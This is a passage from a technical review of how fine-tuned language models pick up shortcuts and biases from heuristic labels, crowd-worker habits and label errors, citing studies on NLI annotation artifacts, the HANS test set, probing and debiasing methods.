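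The model could easily keep relying on tone after training on a random clean set too. Among 50 randomly chosen messages, the correct label should contradict the rule on about eight and tone on only five. A model could memorise five messages over 6,000 training steps without changing how it treats other angry or calm messages. If the company instead chose 50 messages whose correct labels contradict the rule, about 19 of those labels would also contradict tone. That is much better, but the reversed rule would fit all 50.

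Reversing a rule is harder when there are more than two classes. If a rule wrongly labels a message "refund", the correct label might be "delivery", "payment" or "technical problem", so the model has to learn more than that the rule was wrong. Clean labels that contradict the rules therefore carry more information about the target concept than they do in two-class tasks. Results from the two kinds of task may differ even if the models had learned the rules equally strongly.

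### Why contradicting examples might help anyway

Contradicting examples can improve a model even when there is no systematic bias to remove. During training, the gradient that raises the correct label's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that label. If the model has copied a rule and gives the rule's answer a probability of 95%, the gradient is 19 times as large when the correct label contradicts the rule as when it agrees (0.95 versus 0.05). Examples that the model gets wrong have this larger effect whatever caused the mistakes.

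A useful comparison would be to train a model until it had memorised some random wrong labels, then vary how many clean labels contradicted them. If contradicting examples helped just as much there, their effect would not be specific to the bias that a rule creates.

High agreement also makes the clean set less representative. In the refund example, 100 of the 340 complaints lack the word "refund", but a set with 100% agreement contains none of them. It also contains no messages that mention a refund without complaining. Even a model that had never seen the heuristic labels would learn from such a set that the keyword predicts the answer perfectly.

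Training the clean-only model on the same sets would separate these effects, because it starts from the pre-trained weights and has no first-stage bias to unlearn. If its accuracy also fell as agreement rose, some of the fall in the two-stage model would come from the poor choice of examples. Only a larger fall in the two-stage model would suggest that the contradicting examples had corrected something it learned earlier. The two falls might still not be directly comparable, since a model that has already learned the rule might have less accuracy to lose.

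A more direct test would compare the two-stage model's mistakes before and after it trains on the clean examples. In the refund example, the test should focus on the 100 counterexamples to angry tone. A model that relies on tone gets all of them wrong, while one that copies the rule gets 40 right. If the second stage raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on these 100 messages, it would have replaced one bias with another.

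### Errors in the clean labels

The clean labels can also be wrong. Zhu notes that several studies found errors in about 5% of the annotations in CoNLL-03, a widely used dataset of names in news articles that professionals had prepared carefully. An error rate of 5% may not do much harm in a random clean set. But selecting examples whose clean label contradicts the heuristic label raises the share of errors, because when the heuristic label is right, a wrong clean label will contradict it.

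For two classes, let r be the rule's accuracy and e the rate of random errors in the clean labels. The share of apparent contradictions in which the clean label is the wrong one is

r e / [r e + (1 − r)(1 − e)].

With r = 0.84 and e = 0.05, about 22% of the apparent contradictions would teach the model a mistake. With a rule that is 95% accurate, the share rises to 50%. So the more accurate the rule, the more carefully the examples that seem to refute it need to be checked. Having a second person check only the contradictions would catch many of these mistakes with little extra work, but would miss cases where the clean label and the rule are both wrong.

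### Larger models

No published work appears to repeat either analysis with a large language model, or with labels from one. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the main comparison between clean and heuristic labels, but used BERT, RoBERTa and related models. It is therefore unclear whether much larger models need contradicting examples as much.

Zhu tested large language models on translation, and the results suggest that the quality of a small training set matters more than its size. Fine-tuning on 32 high-quality sentence pairs produced better translations than fine-tuning on 1,024 medium-quality pairs. Even a small amount of noise could mislead the models substantially. Zhu argues that the models already know how to translate before fine-tuning, and that the examples mainly show them what the task requires. Poor examples may then teach them to translate poorly even though they can do better.

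The models were less sensitive to noise in languages that were rare in their pre-training text. A model that knows a language well may more easily imitate the faults in a bad translation. If so, pre-training gives the model more ways to understand the intended task but also makes some errors easier to copy. However, these results are only loosely comparable to those for labelling rules, because a translation, unlike a classification label, can be partly wrong in many ways.

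Zhu also found a use for the poorer translations. After ordinary fine-tuning, training the models to prefer better translations over worse ones substantially improved the translations they produced. Similarly, a model could be trained to prefer the correct label for a message over the heuristic label. But with two classes, such a pair exists only where the labels are opposite, so in the refund example every pair would also favour the reversed rule.

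## Biases in crowd-sourced labels

A company that labels its data with a rule can run that rule on new texts to check whether its model copies the rule. Crowd workers don't follow such a rule, but they have habits that a model can also learn.

To build SNLI and MultiNLI, two widely used NLI datasets, researchers showed workers a sentence (the premise) and asked them to write three more (the hypotheses). One had to be definitely true given the premise (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). Workers wrote each hypothesis to fit its label, so most of the labels are correct, but the way they wrote the hypotheses introduced bias.

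### Wording that gives away the label

In natural language inference (NLI) datasets, a classifier can often predict whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, which should be impossible. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier based on words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. It was right on 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MultiNLI, compared with 34.3% and 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues also beat that baseline with hypotheses alone in six of ten NLI datasets.

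To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues calculated

PMI(word, class) = log [p(word, class) / (p(word) p(class))],

which is positive when a word is more common in one class than in the data as a whole. Contradictions tended to contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", since negation is an easy way to deny a premise. "Sleeping" was another sign of contradiction because it rules out almost any activity. Neutral hypotheses often added a reason or an adjective, and entailed ones used general words such as "animal". Some of these habits may come from the instructions. The example in the SNLI guidelines had a premise about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed hypothesis, and both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment.

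No single worker habit explains much of the data. Of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in MultiNLI, the most frequent appeared in only 7.6% of contradictions. Length was also a clue to the label, as about half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral. Some workers apparently produced entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If the classes were equally common, about 96% of such hypotheses would be entailed.

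Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into examples that fastText had classified correctly and those it had got wrong. On SNLI, the best of three stronger models, which were given both sentences, scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on these cues. The gap is some evidence for this, but a hypothesis without an obvious cue may also be harder to compare with its premise. Recognizing a contradiction without a negation, for example, may require more knowledge of the world.

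Deleting the easy examples can create a new bias. If researchers remove every contradiction containing "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model can learn to treat it as a sign that a hypothesis is not a contradiction. The refund example had the same problem when every clean label contradicted the rule.

For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), workers instead spent three rounds writing hypotheses to fool existing models. RoBERTa trained only on these data scored 43.3% in the second round and 43.0% in the third. Given only the hypotheses, it still scored 42.6% and 41.5%, well above the 33% expected from guessing. The new examples were much harder, but their hypotheses still contained some cues to the label, and adding the premise barely improved RoBERTa's accuracy in those two rounds.

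### Habits of individual workers

A few crowd workers often write most of a dataset. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA on science and CommonsenseQA on everyday knowledge. One worker wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. Geva et al. fine-tuned BERT on each dataset, with and without a code identifying who wrote each example.

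| Dataset | Workers | Examples | Accuracy without the code | Accuracy with the code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 5,457 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 11,096 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MultiNLI | 380 | 402,517 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12), but the other two gains are statistically significant. BERT could also often identify the writer from the text. Its F1 scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive CommonsenseQA workers, but below 0.5 in MultiNLI.

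A random split puts examples from the same workers in both the training and test data. Geva and colleagues instead tested BERT on groups of five workers whose examples it had never seen. On OpenBookQA, its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split for all five groups they tried, though each group had written only about 45 to 130 questions. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell for three of the five groups, by at most 4.6 points.

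Geva and colleagues tested whether some workers simply write harder questions by holding out one productive worker at a time, then moving 10% to 30% of that worker's examples into the training data. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the questions weren't inherently too hard. The gain may have come from learning the worker's phrasing, from repeated subjects, or from both. Accuracy barely changed in MultiNLI, which suggests that its workers differed mostly in how hard their examples were. Bias there is therefore more likely to come from habits that many workers share than from individual ones.

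### HANS and its three shortcuts

Crowd workers tend to reuse the premise's words when they write an entailed hypothesis. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test set called HANS to check whether models learn to predict entailment from this word overlap. HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and every hypothesis consists of words from its premise. Half of the hypotheses are entailed, so a model that always answers "entailed" scores 50%.

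The table has one non-entailed pair for each of the three shortcuts in HANS, with the accuracy of a BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI.

| The shortcut assumes that a premise entails | Premise | Hypothesis | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Any sentence made from its words (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
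| Any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Any complete grammatical unit in it (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

On the ordinary MultiNLI test, the same model scored 84%. Few of its training examples contradicted the shortcuts. Among 392,702 examples, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that supported the lexical overlap shortcut and 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of the 261, only the premise had a negation, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model could label those correctly by learning another shortcut, that a negation only in the premise means contradiction.

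BERT followed the shortcuts more consistently for some sentence types than others. It was always wrong when the hypothesis simply swapped subject and object, but right 39% of the time on pairs such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists". The sentences are awkward, and crowd workers scored only 76% on a sample of them, while linguists scored 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why BERT's errors were so one-sided.

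### HANS scores since 2019

The 2019 scores are for BERT, an early model whose results vary greatly between training runs. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) fine-tuned BERT five times, and it averaged 32.4% accuracy on the non-entailed pairs, while RoBERTa scored 50.1%. Two BERT runs that differed only in their random starting point scored 67.6% and 52.8% on HANS as a whole. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored only 52.4% overall and 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs.

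Some newer models also do poorly. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model from 2025, scored 52.3% when prompted with a few examples. That figure combines entailed and non-entailed pairs, so it could reflect guessing as easily as reliance on overlap. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), LLaMA and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small part of MultiNLI scored 39.2% and 45.1% on non-entailed pairs, better than the original BERT but still below chance.

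There appears to be no published HANS score for a frontier model of 2026. Related tests suggest that the strongest models would do much better. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on judging whether a conclusion followed from its premises, believable or not. Six scored above 95%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6%. Grammar was still a problem in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), which used sentences with nested clauses. Models that reason step by step were more accurate, but their written reasoning sometimes favoured a plausible meaning over the one the grammar required. Stronger models have appeared since both tests.

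Prompted models may also depend less on the habits of one dataset's workers. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested models on MultiNLI examples with every noun deleted, which removes most of what the sentences are about. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which were not fine-tuned for the task, kept 56% and 49%. RoBERTa may have made more use of the cues that remained, such as negation. The comparison is rough because the paper corrected some models' scores, but not RoBERTa's, for a tendency to favour one answer.

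New datasets can still contain the overlap cue. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, checks for it with a rule that predicts entailment at high overlap, contradiction at medium overlap and neutral at low overlap. The rule scored an F1 of 57% on the unfiltered examples. Filtering lowered this to 54% on the normal test set and 40% on the hard one.

### The opposite bias at low overlap

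HANS covers only pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) covered the full range of word overlap, measured as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI and tested it on SNLI.

| Words of the hypothesis found in the premise | Accuracy on entailed pairs | Accuracy on non-entailed pairs |
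|---|---:|---:|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| Above 0% but under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% |

The strong bias towards entailment occurred only at full overlap. Below 60% overlap, BERT increasingly favoured non-entailment, which Rajaee and colleagues call the reverse bias. RoBERTa had a weaker form of it. Three methods that had improved accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs did little to correct the reverse bias.

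Part of this gap may arise because the entailed pairs are difficult. A model has to recognise several paraphrases to see that people playing poker at a table are "gathered around a flat surface to play a card game". If it misses them, it will probably predict "neutral", which counts as non-entailment. The low score on entailed pairs is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than BERT's failure on swapped subjects and objects, where every word is familiar. Either way, a model that passes HANS may still do badly when the two sentences are worded differently.

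### Errors built from real disagreement

Workers who label existing texts, for example by marking comments as toxic or not, can introduce bias through their judgements instead of their writing. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, studied such errors using datasets that several people had labelled. They replaced some of the final labels with labels from workers who had disagreed with them. They either chose these dissenting labels at random or used all of one worker's before moving on to the next worker. They also replaced experts' labels with the crowd's majority label wherever the two differed.

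In one task, Chong and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, to label each word in a set of tweets with its part of speech, using training data with up to 20% wrong labels. The model's accuracy on correct test labels stayed high when the errors were random, but fell steadily as human errors increased. When the test labels contained the same kind of human errors, accuracy appeared to rise, much as in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation of a biased annotator.

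The crowd's majority label differed from the experts' for 20.5% of the words. A model trained on the majority labels agreed with the crowd on 89.3% of the test words but with the experts on only 82.0%. If the crowd's error rate was the same on the test words, the model must have repeated the crowd's errors on at least 9.8% of test words, or nearly half of those the crowd got wrong. The model was slightly more accurate than the crowd, so it also corrected some errors.

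These errors were harder to find than artificial ones because their losses overlapped with those on correct labels, whereas random wrong labels had distinctly high losses. When 5% of the labels were human errors, checking the 5% of words with the highest loss found 65% of the errors. For the majority labels, checking the top 20.5% found only 47% of the errors. Some overlap is likely even if the model hasn't learned the errors, because people disagree most about ambiguous cases. The model's close agreement with the crowd is better evidence that it had learned them.

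### How crowd labels differ from heuristic labels

The company in the refund example knows its rule, but with crowd data someone first has to guess the workers' habits. Searching for wrong labels won't help much when workers wrote the examples to fit the labels. MultiNLI has few contradicting examples in the sense of correctly labelled counterexamples to those habits.

Biases can also occur together, and evidence against one may support another, as in the refund example. The 133 MultiNLI pairs with a negation only in the premise contradict the overlap shortcut but train a model to rely on negation.

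The test set usually shares these biases because the same workers wrote it. Geva and colleagues recommend using different workers for the training and test sets. This would reveal when a model relies on one worker's phrasing, but not when it relies on habits that all the workers picked up from the same instructions, such as describing dogs as "animals outdoors."

### From a correlation to its use and origin

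A correlation in the data shows only what a model could learn, so fastText's success doesn't prove that BERT relies on the word "nobody". HANS is stronger evidence because it separates word overlap from the correct label, but it doesn't show how the model came to make its mistakes.

Delbari and Pilehvar tested whether the correlation in MultiNLI was responsible. They sorted its training examples into 100 bands by word overlap and kept equal numbers of the three labels in each band. BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs rose from 32.4% to 48.8%, but on entailed pairs it fell from 97.7% to 79.1%, so overall accuracy hardly changed. They argue that if overlap had been the main cause, overall accuracy should have risen.

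However, the scores imply that after balancing, BERT predicted "entailed" for about 65% of the pairs, down from 83%. Balancing weakened its bias toward that label, although the smaller training set may have contributed. But it didn't teach BERT how to judge the pairs, which fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that balanced labels don't supply missing knowledge.

Delbari and Pilehvar believe that BERT already encoded this knowledge. A simple classifier trained on BERT's internal representations separated entailed from non-entailed HANS pairs with 95.6% accuracy. But all pairs from the same HANS template have the same label, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the templates.

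The bias also does not have to come from pre-training. McCoy and colleagues tested three models without BERT's kind of pre-training, and none of the models was right on more than 11% of the non-entailed pairs for any of the shortcuts. One model did not use word order, so it could not have done well on the lexical overlap pairs, but the other two had access to it.

Rajaee and colleagues tested BERT before fine-tuning by having it fill a gap between the two sentences of each pair with "yes", "maybe" or "no". It scored 57.5% on entailed HANS pairs and 53.1% on non-entailed ones. After fine-tuning on a few dozen examples, it scored 98.3% and 3.3%. The untuned model could barely do the task, with 42% accuracy on MultiNLI, so its balanced scores don't rule out an existing bias. Pre-training may also have made word overlap easy to detect, which would help explain why so few examples produced the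 bias.

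## Comparing models before and after fine-tuning

If a bias appears only after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning examples must have contributed to it, but pre-training may still have determined which texts it affects. In the refund example, the labels connect an angry tone with complaints, but a model can apply that connection to insults missing from the examples only if it already recognises them as angry. Rajaee and colleagues could not determine the source of BERT's overlap bias because BERT could barely do the task before fine-tuning. Other researchers have compared stronger models before and after fine-tuning, or examined how fine-tuning changes a model's representations, the lists of numbers the network converts text into.

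### Labels that extend to a whole topic

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, studied labels that correlate with a whole concept rather than a single word. If most of the training reviews that mention food are positive, a model may lean towards "positive" for any review about food, including a complaint about a "Thai steak", even if those words never occurred in training. They attribute this to the model representing words for the same topic similarly, so that a label learned for some of them extends to the others.

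They measured the bias by comparing accuracy on texts with and without the topic. Let Δ₁ be the model's accuracy on positive texts that mention the topic minus its accuracy on positive texts that do not, and let Δ₀ be the same difference for negative texts. The bias is then

Δ₁ − Δ₀.

If mentioning food raises accuracy on positive reviews from 90% to 94% and lowers it on negative reviews from 90% to 82%, the bias is 4 − (−8) = 12 points. Accuracy averaged over the two groups falls by only 2 points, so it would not show most of the bias.

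Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on reviews and on yes/no questions. For each topic, they also made a biased training set with only one kind of label for texts about that topic. For the topics below, they removed the negative reviews, or the questions whose answer was "no". Removing these counterexamples left the remaining labels as accurate as before.

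| Topic | Texts | DistilBERT, all data | DistilBERT, counterexamples removed | LLaMA2, all data | LLaMA2, counterexamples removed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Food | Restaurant reviews | −0.7 | 14.9 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Service | Restaurant reviews | −0.3 | 13.1 | −3.4 | 3.1 |
| Colour | Shoe reviews | 1.4 | 15.0 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| Style | Shoe reviews | 11.6 | 13.7 | 16.0 | 17.3 |
| Music | Film reviews | 12.1 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
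| History | Yes/no questions | 5.2 | 50.6 | 0.8 | 2.7 |

DistilBERT had almost no bias on food, service and colour before fine-tuning, but the choice of training examples gave it a large bias on all three. The figure for history is less reliable because DistilBERT answered only about 56% of those questions correctly. LLaMA2 usually changed less. Its pre-training may explain this, but so may the training method, since the researchers trained all of DistilBERT but only a small set of added weights in LLaMA2.

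Some of the measured bias may not come from fine-tuning. GPT-3.5, which the researchers did not fine-tune, classified the shoe reviews after seeing eight examples with balanced labels, and its bias for style was also 11.6 points. Negative reviews that mention style may be harder to classify, for instance because they praise the look of a shoe that hurts. The measure also doesn't distinguish a topic from other features that tend to occur with it. The keyword rule in the refund table has a measured bias of 90 points for angry tone, even though it ignores tone, because angry messages mention refunds more often.

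The evidence that labels spread through similar representations is weaker. Zhou and colleagues grouped words for the size, colour and style of shoes by the similarity of their representations, and the groups largely matched those topics. But the representations came from a DistilBERT model they had already fine-tuned on shoe reviews, so the grouping may not come from pre-training alone.

Before training, they also hid the ten words most strongly associated with each topic. The average size of the bias across eight topics fell only from 4.9 to 4.4 points, so they concluded that the shortcut did not depend on a few words. But they chose the words by PMI, which favours rare ones. The ten words for the topic of size included "9m", "8w" and "c/d", so many common words about size probably remained, and the model could have learned to link each of them to a label separately. A better test would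 pair a label with half of a topic's words and measure the bias on the other half.

### Word overlap in RoBERTa

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, found evidence that fine-tuning creates a bias. Before any fine-tuning, they gave RoBERTa-large the same kind of fill-in-the-gap prompt that Rajaee and colleagues gave BERT. They then fine-tuned it with this prompt on up to 512 examples per label, separately for MultiNLI, SNLI and pairs of questions from Quora. They tested the models on HANS, Scramble and PAWS respectively, which are sets in which shared words are often misleading.

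| Test | Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with a penalty |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MultiNLI | Accuracy | 51.1 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| HANS | Accuracy | 62.6 | 54.8 | 60.2 |
| SNLI | Accuracy | 49.7 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| Scramble | Accuracy | 64.7 | 50.1 | 55.4 |
| Quora questions | F1 | 35.4 | 82.1 | 81.5 |
| PAWS | F1 | 51.8 | 29.6 | 37.1 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved performance on the ordinary tests but lowered it on all three misleading ones. The change was largest for HANS pairs whose second sentence rearranges words from the first. Accuracy reached 100% on the entailed pairs and fell below 10% on the non-entailed pairs. Changing the number of passes through the data made little difference, so the number of examples seems to matter more than the length of training.

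Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large was poor at NLI, scoring 51% on MultiNLI, where guessing would score about 33%. But it scored 63% on HANS, which is clearly above chance, whereas BERT had averaged only about 55% in Rajaee and colleagues' test. RoBERTa-large therefore had some usable knowledge of the HANS sentences, and its answers to them got worse after fine-tuning.

The last column of the table shows the effect of penalising changes to the pre-trained weights. If θᵢ is a weight during fine-tuning and θᵢ* is its pre-trained value, the loss becomes

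α L_task + (1 − α)(λ/2) Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where L_task is the ordinary loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty and α balances the two terms. The training procedure gradually gives the ordinary loss more weight. The penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS and about a third of the losses on the other two misleading tests, at a cost of less than two points on the ordinary ones. Keeping the lower 18 layers fixed worked less well. It improved HANS and PAWS but lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by nearly eight points, and it made Scramble worse.

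Utama and colleagues describe the problem as forgetting. The penalty would also help if the model had learned a new shortcut without forgetting anything, because it limits both kinds of change.

### Neutral words that acquire a label

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) created correlations by filtering Amazon reviews so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on these reviews, then looked up each word's nearest neighbours, the words with the most similar representations, to see what fine-tuning had changed inside the model.

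Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "flawed" and "disappointing", while "book" had moved close to "perfect". The same thing happened with a naturally occurring correlation. In a balanced set of online comments, 94% of those that mentioned Canada were toxic, and fine-tuning moved "Canada" from among words such as "Spain" and "Australia" to among insults.

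Chew and colleagues also measured these shifts. They took a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning and used a model trained on unbiased reviews to estimate how positive those neighbours were. For "movie", the estimates changed by an average of 67 percentage points. When they fine-tuned on unbiased reviews instead, the change was 0.1 points.

They conclude that such words lose their meaning, and that this loss is how a model comes to rely on them. The measurement doesn't establish either claim. They fed each word to the model alone and took its representation from the last layer, which fine-tuning organises by label. A word that the model treats as negative will end up near other negative words there, even if earlier layers still encode its meaning. The model's reliance on the word could also cause this movement, rather than result from it.

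Their remedy, called NFL (for "doN't Forget your Language"), limits how far fine-tuning can change the model. The table gives the accuracy of the four versions they tried on the Amazon reviews. The right-hand column covers reviews containing "book" or "movie" from the unfiltered data, where neither word determines the label.

| Training | Reviews with the correlation | Reviews without it |
|---|---:|---:|
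| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| NFL: train only the output layer | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| NFL: penalise changes to the representations | 92.9% | 85.7% |
| NFL: penalise changes to the weights | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| NFL: train the output layer and a set of added inputs | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unbiased reviews | 94.8% | 95.6% |

Much as Utama and colleagues did, the researchers penalised changes to the weights, which removed most of the damage without any counterexamples. On the toxic comments, where they had linked the word "people" to toxicity, the penalty raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, close to the 82% of a model trained on unbiased comments.

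When only the output layer is trained, the rest of the network stays as pre-training left it, so the representations of words cannot change. Accuracy still falls by 12 points when the correlation is absent, so the output layer can evidently attach the wrong label to "movie" by itself. Changes in the representations made the bias much worse but were not necessary for it.

Chew and colleagues acknowledge that NFL depends on the pre-trained model not already having the bias. If the pre-trained model already associated a nationality with hostility, for example, keeping the weights close to their pre-trained values would help preserve that association.

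### How pre-training and labels can both contribute

The word "film" scored only 0.03 points in the biased model, although it was one of the nearest neighbours of "movie" before fine-tuning. If labels spread freely between similar words, "film" should have become negative too. It probably didn't because the researchers had filtered only the reviews that contained "book" or "movie". Reviews that said "film" instead could still have either label, so the training data contained counterexamples.

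"Thai steak" has no such protection if it never occurs in training. Pre-trained similarity probably matters most for words that are rare in the training data, while the labels matter more for common ones. None of these studies tested this directly, but it would explain why Chew and colleagues saw no spread to a frequent word and why Zhou and colleagues expect spread to rare ones.

A bias can therefore start with the labels and spread to new wording because of pre-training. Pre-training also extends what the labels teach correctly. If the company's model learns that a message about a parcel that "never arrived" is a complaint, pre-training helps it to recognise a complaint about one that "failed to turn up". A model that could not generalise in this way would be less likely to spread a bias, but it would also miss more complaints.

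Comparing one model before and after fine-tuning can miss part of what pre-training contributes. A preference for an easily extracted feature may not affect a model's answers until the model is fine-tuned on labelled examples. To detect this preference, researchers have to fine-tune models with different pre-training on the same labels, as Warstadt and colleagues did with their versions of RoBERTa. Chew and colleagues made a smaller comparison of this kind and found that NFL left less bias in models with better pre-training. However, they compared only three models (BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3), which differ in design as well as in pre-training text.

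### Probing BERT as a bias develops

Probing tests what information a model's representations contain. Researchers keep the model's weights fixed and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of a text from the model's representation of it. If the probe does better than chance on new texts, the representations contain information about that property, but the model may not use that information. For example, a probe might predict the length of a customer's message from the representations of a model whose answers do not depend on length.

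A probe can also learn part of its task on its own. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained a probe to tell whether every word of a hypothesis occurs in its premise. The probe was right 60% of the time on an untrained copy of BERT with random weights, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025) used probes to study when BERT adopts the three shortcuts that HANS tests for. They fine-tuned BERT-large on different numbers of MultiNLI examples, keeping only entailments and contradictions. They then trained separate probes for MultiNLI and HANS to predict the correct answer from the second-to-last layer.

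| Examples used for fine-tuning | Probe accuracy on MultiNLI | Probe accuracy on HANS |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 59% | 61% |
| 25 | 59% | 67% |
| 100 | 58% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 70% |
| 8,000 | 73% | 58% |
| 16,000 | 86% | 72% |
| 8,000 from MultiNLI and 8,000 from HANS | 83% | 83% |

The study treats a gap between a model's MultiNLI and HANS scores as a sign that the model relies on shortcuts. By that measure, the shortcuts are absent after pre-training and emerge somewhere above 1,000 fine-tuning examples. Most of the gap arises in the last five layers. DeBERTa also showed no gap before fine-tuning, scoring 68% on MultiNLI and 70% on HANS. This is stronger evidence than BERT's result, because BERT's scores before fine-tuning were close to chance.

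However, the gap is an indirect measure. It compares how easily a probe can learn the answers to two different sets of questions, and the HANS probe may have learned the templates, as Delbari and Pilehvar's classifier did. The fall to 58% after 8,000 examples is unexplained. It recurred in repeated runs but was smaller in the last layer.

The threshold of 1,000 examples is also doubtful, because in Rajaee and colleagues' experiment BERT's answers became heavily one-sided after a few dozen. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux always made five passes through the data in batches of eight, so training on 25 examples updated the model's weights only about 20 times. That may have been too few updates for the model to learn much.

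After fine-tuning on 16,000 examples, BERT's own answers on HANS were still close to chance, but a probe trained on labelled HANS pairs could extract the correct answer from its representations 72% of the time. Another kind of probe is trained without the correct answers and looks for a pattern in the representations that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. It also stayed near chance. BERT's representations therefore contained information about the right answer, but finding it took training on labelled pairs.

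Chew and colleagues took a model fine-tuned on biased data and retrained only its output layer on unbiased reviews. On reviews that contain "book" or "movie" but where those words don't correlate with the label, accuracy rose from 53% to 83% with 5% of the unbiased data, and to 89% with all of it. The rest of the network had retained much of the information needed to classify these reviews, even though the biased model's accuracy on them was little better than chance.

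### Debiased models that encode more about the shortcut

If a model can ignore information that it encodes, making its answers less biased need not remove the shortcut from its representations. Mendelson and Belinkov tested this with several methods that discourage a model from using shortcuts. These methods rely on a deliberately weak model, which learns little except the shortcut. One of them multiplies the main model's loss on each example by

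(1 − p_b)^γ,

where p_b is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label and γ controls the strength of the effect. With γ = 2, an example that the weak model gets right with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.01. An example for which it gives the correct label only 30% has a weight of 0.49. The main model thus learns mostly from examples that the shortcut does not solve.

Mendelson and Belinkov then measured how easily a probe could tell whether the premise contained every word of the hypothesis. Like Lovering and colleagues, they based their measure on description length. They divided the bits needed without any information from the model by the bits needed with the probe, so a higher figure means overlap is easier to extract.

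| Version of BERT | Ease of extracting overlap | Accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – |
| Pre-trained | 1.9 | – |
| Fine-tuned on MultiNLI | 3.2 | 39% |
| Debiased (eight versions) | 3.6 to 4.9 | 53% to 75% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made overlap easier to extract, and debiasing made it easier still, but overlap was much less likely to cause errors in the debiased models. Raising γ from 1 to 4 strengthened the effect. In six of seven comparisons across datasets and kinds of bias, the bias tended to be easiest to extract from the models that improved most on difficult examples. However, each comparison covered only six to eight models, and on SNLI two debiasing methods made overlap harder to extract than ordinary fine-tuning did.

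Mendelson and Belinkov take this as evidence that current methods are poor at producing unbiased representations, but they add that it isn't necessarily a bad thing. Information about overlap can be useful. A model that detects that "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" contain the same words can then compare their order. Likewise, if a probe could still detect angry tone in the company's complaints model after the correction, the correction might still have worked.

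### Blocking a correlate that nobody has named

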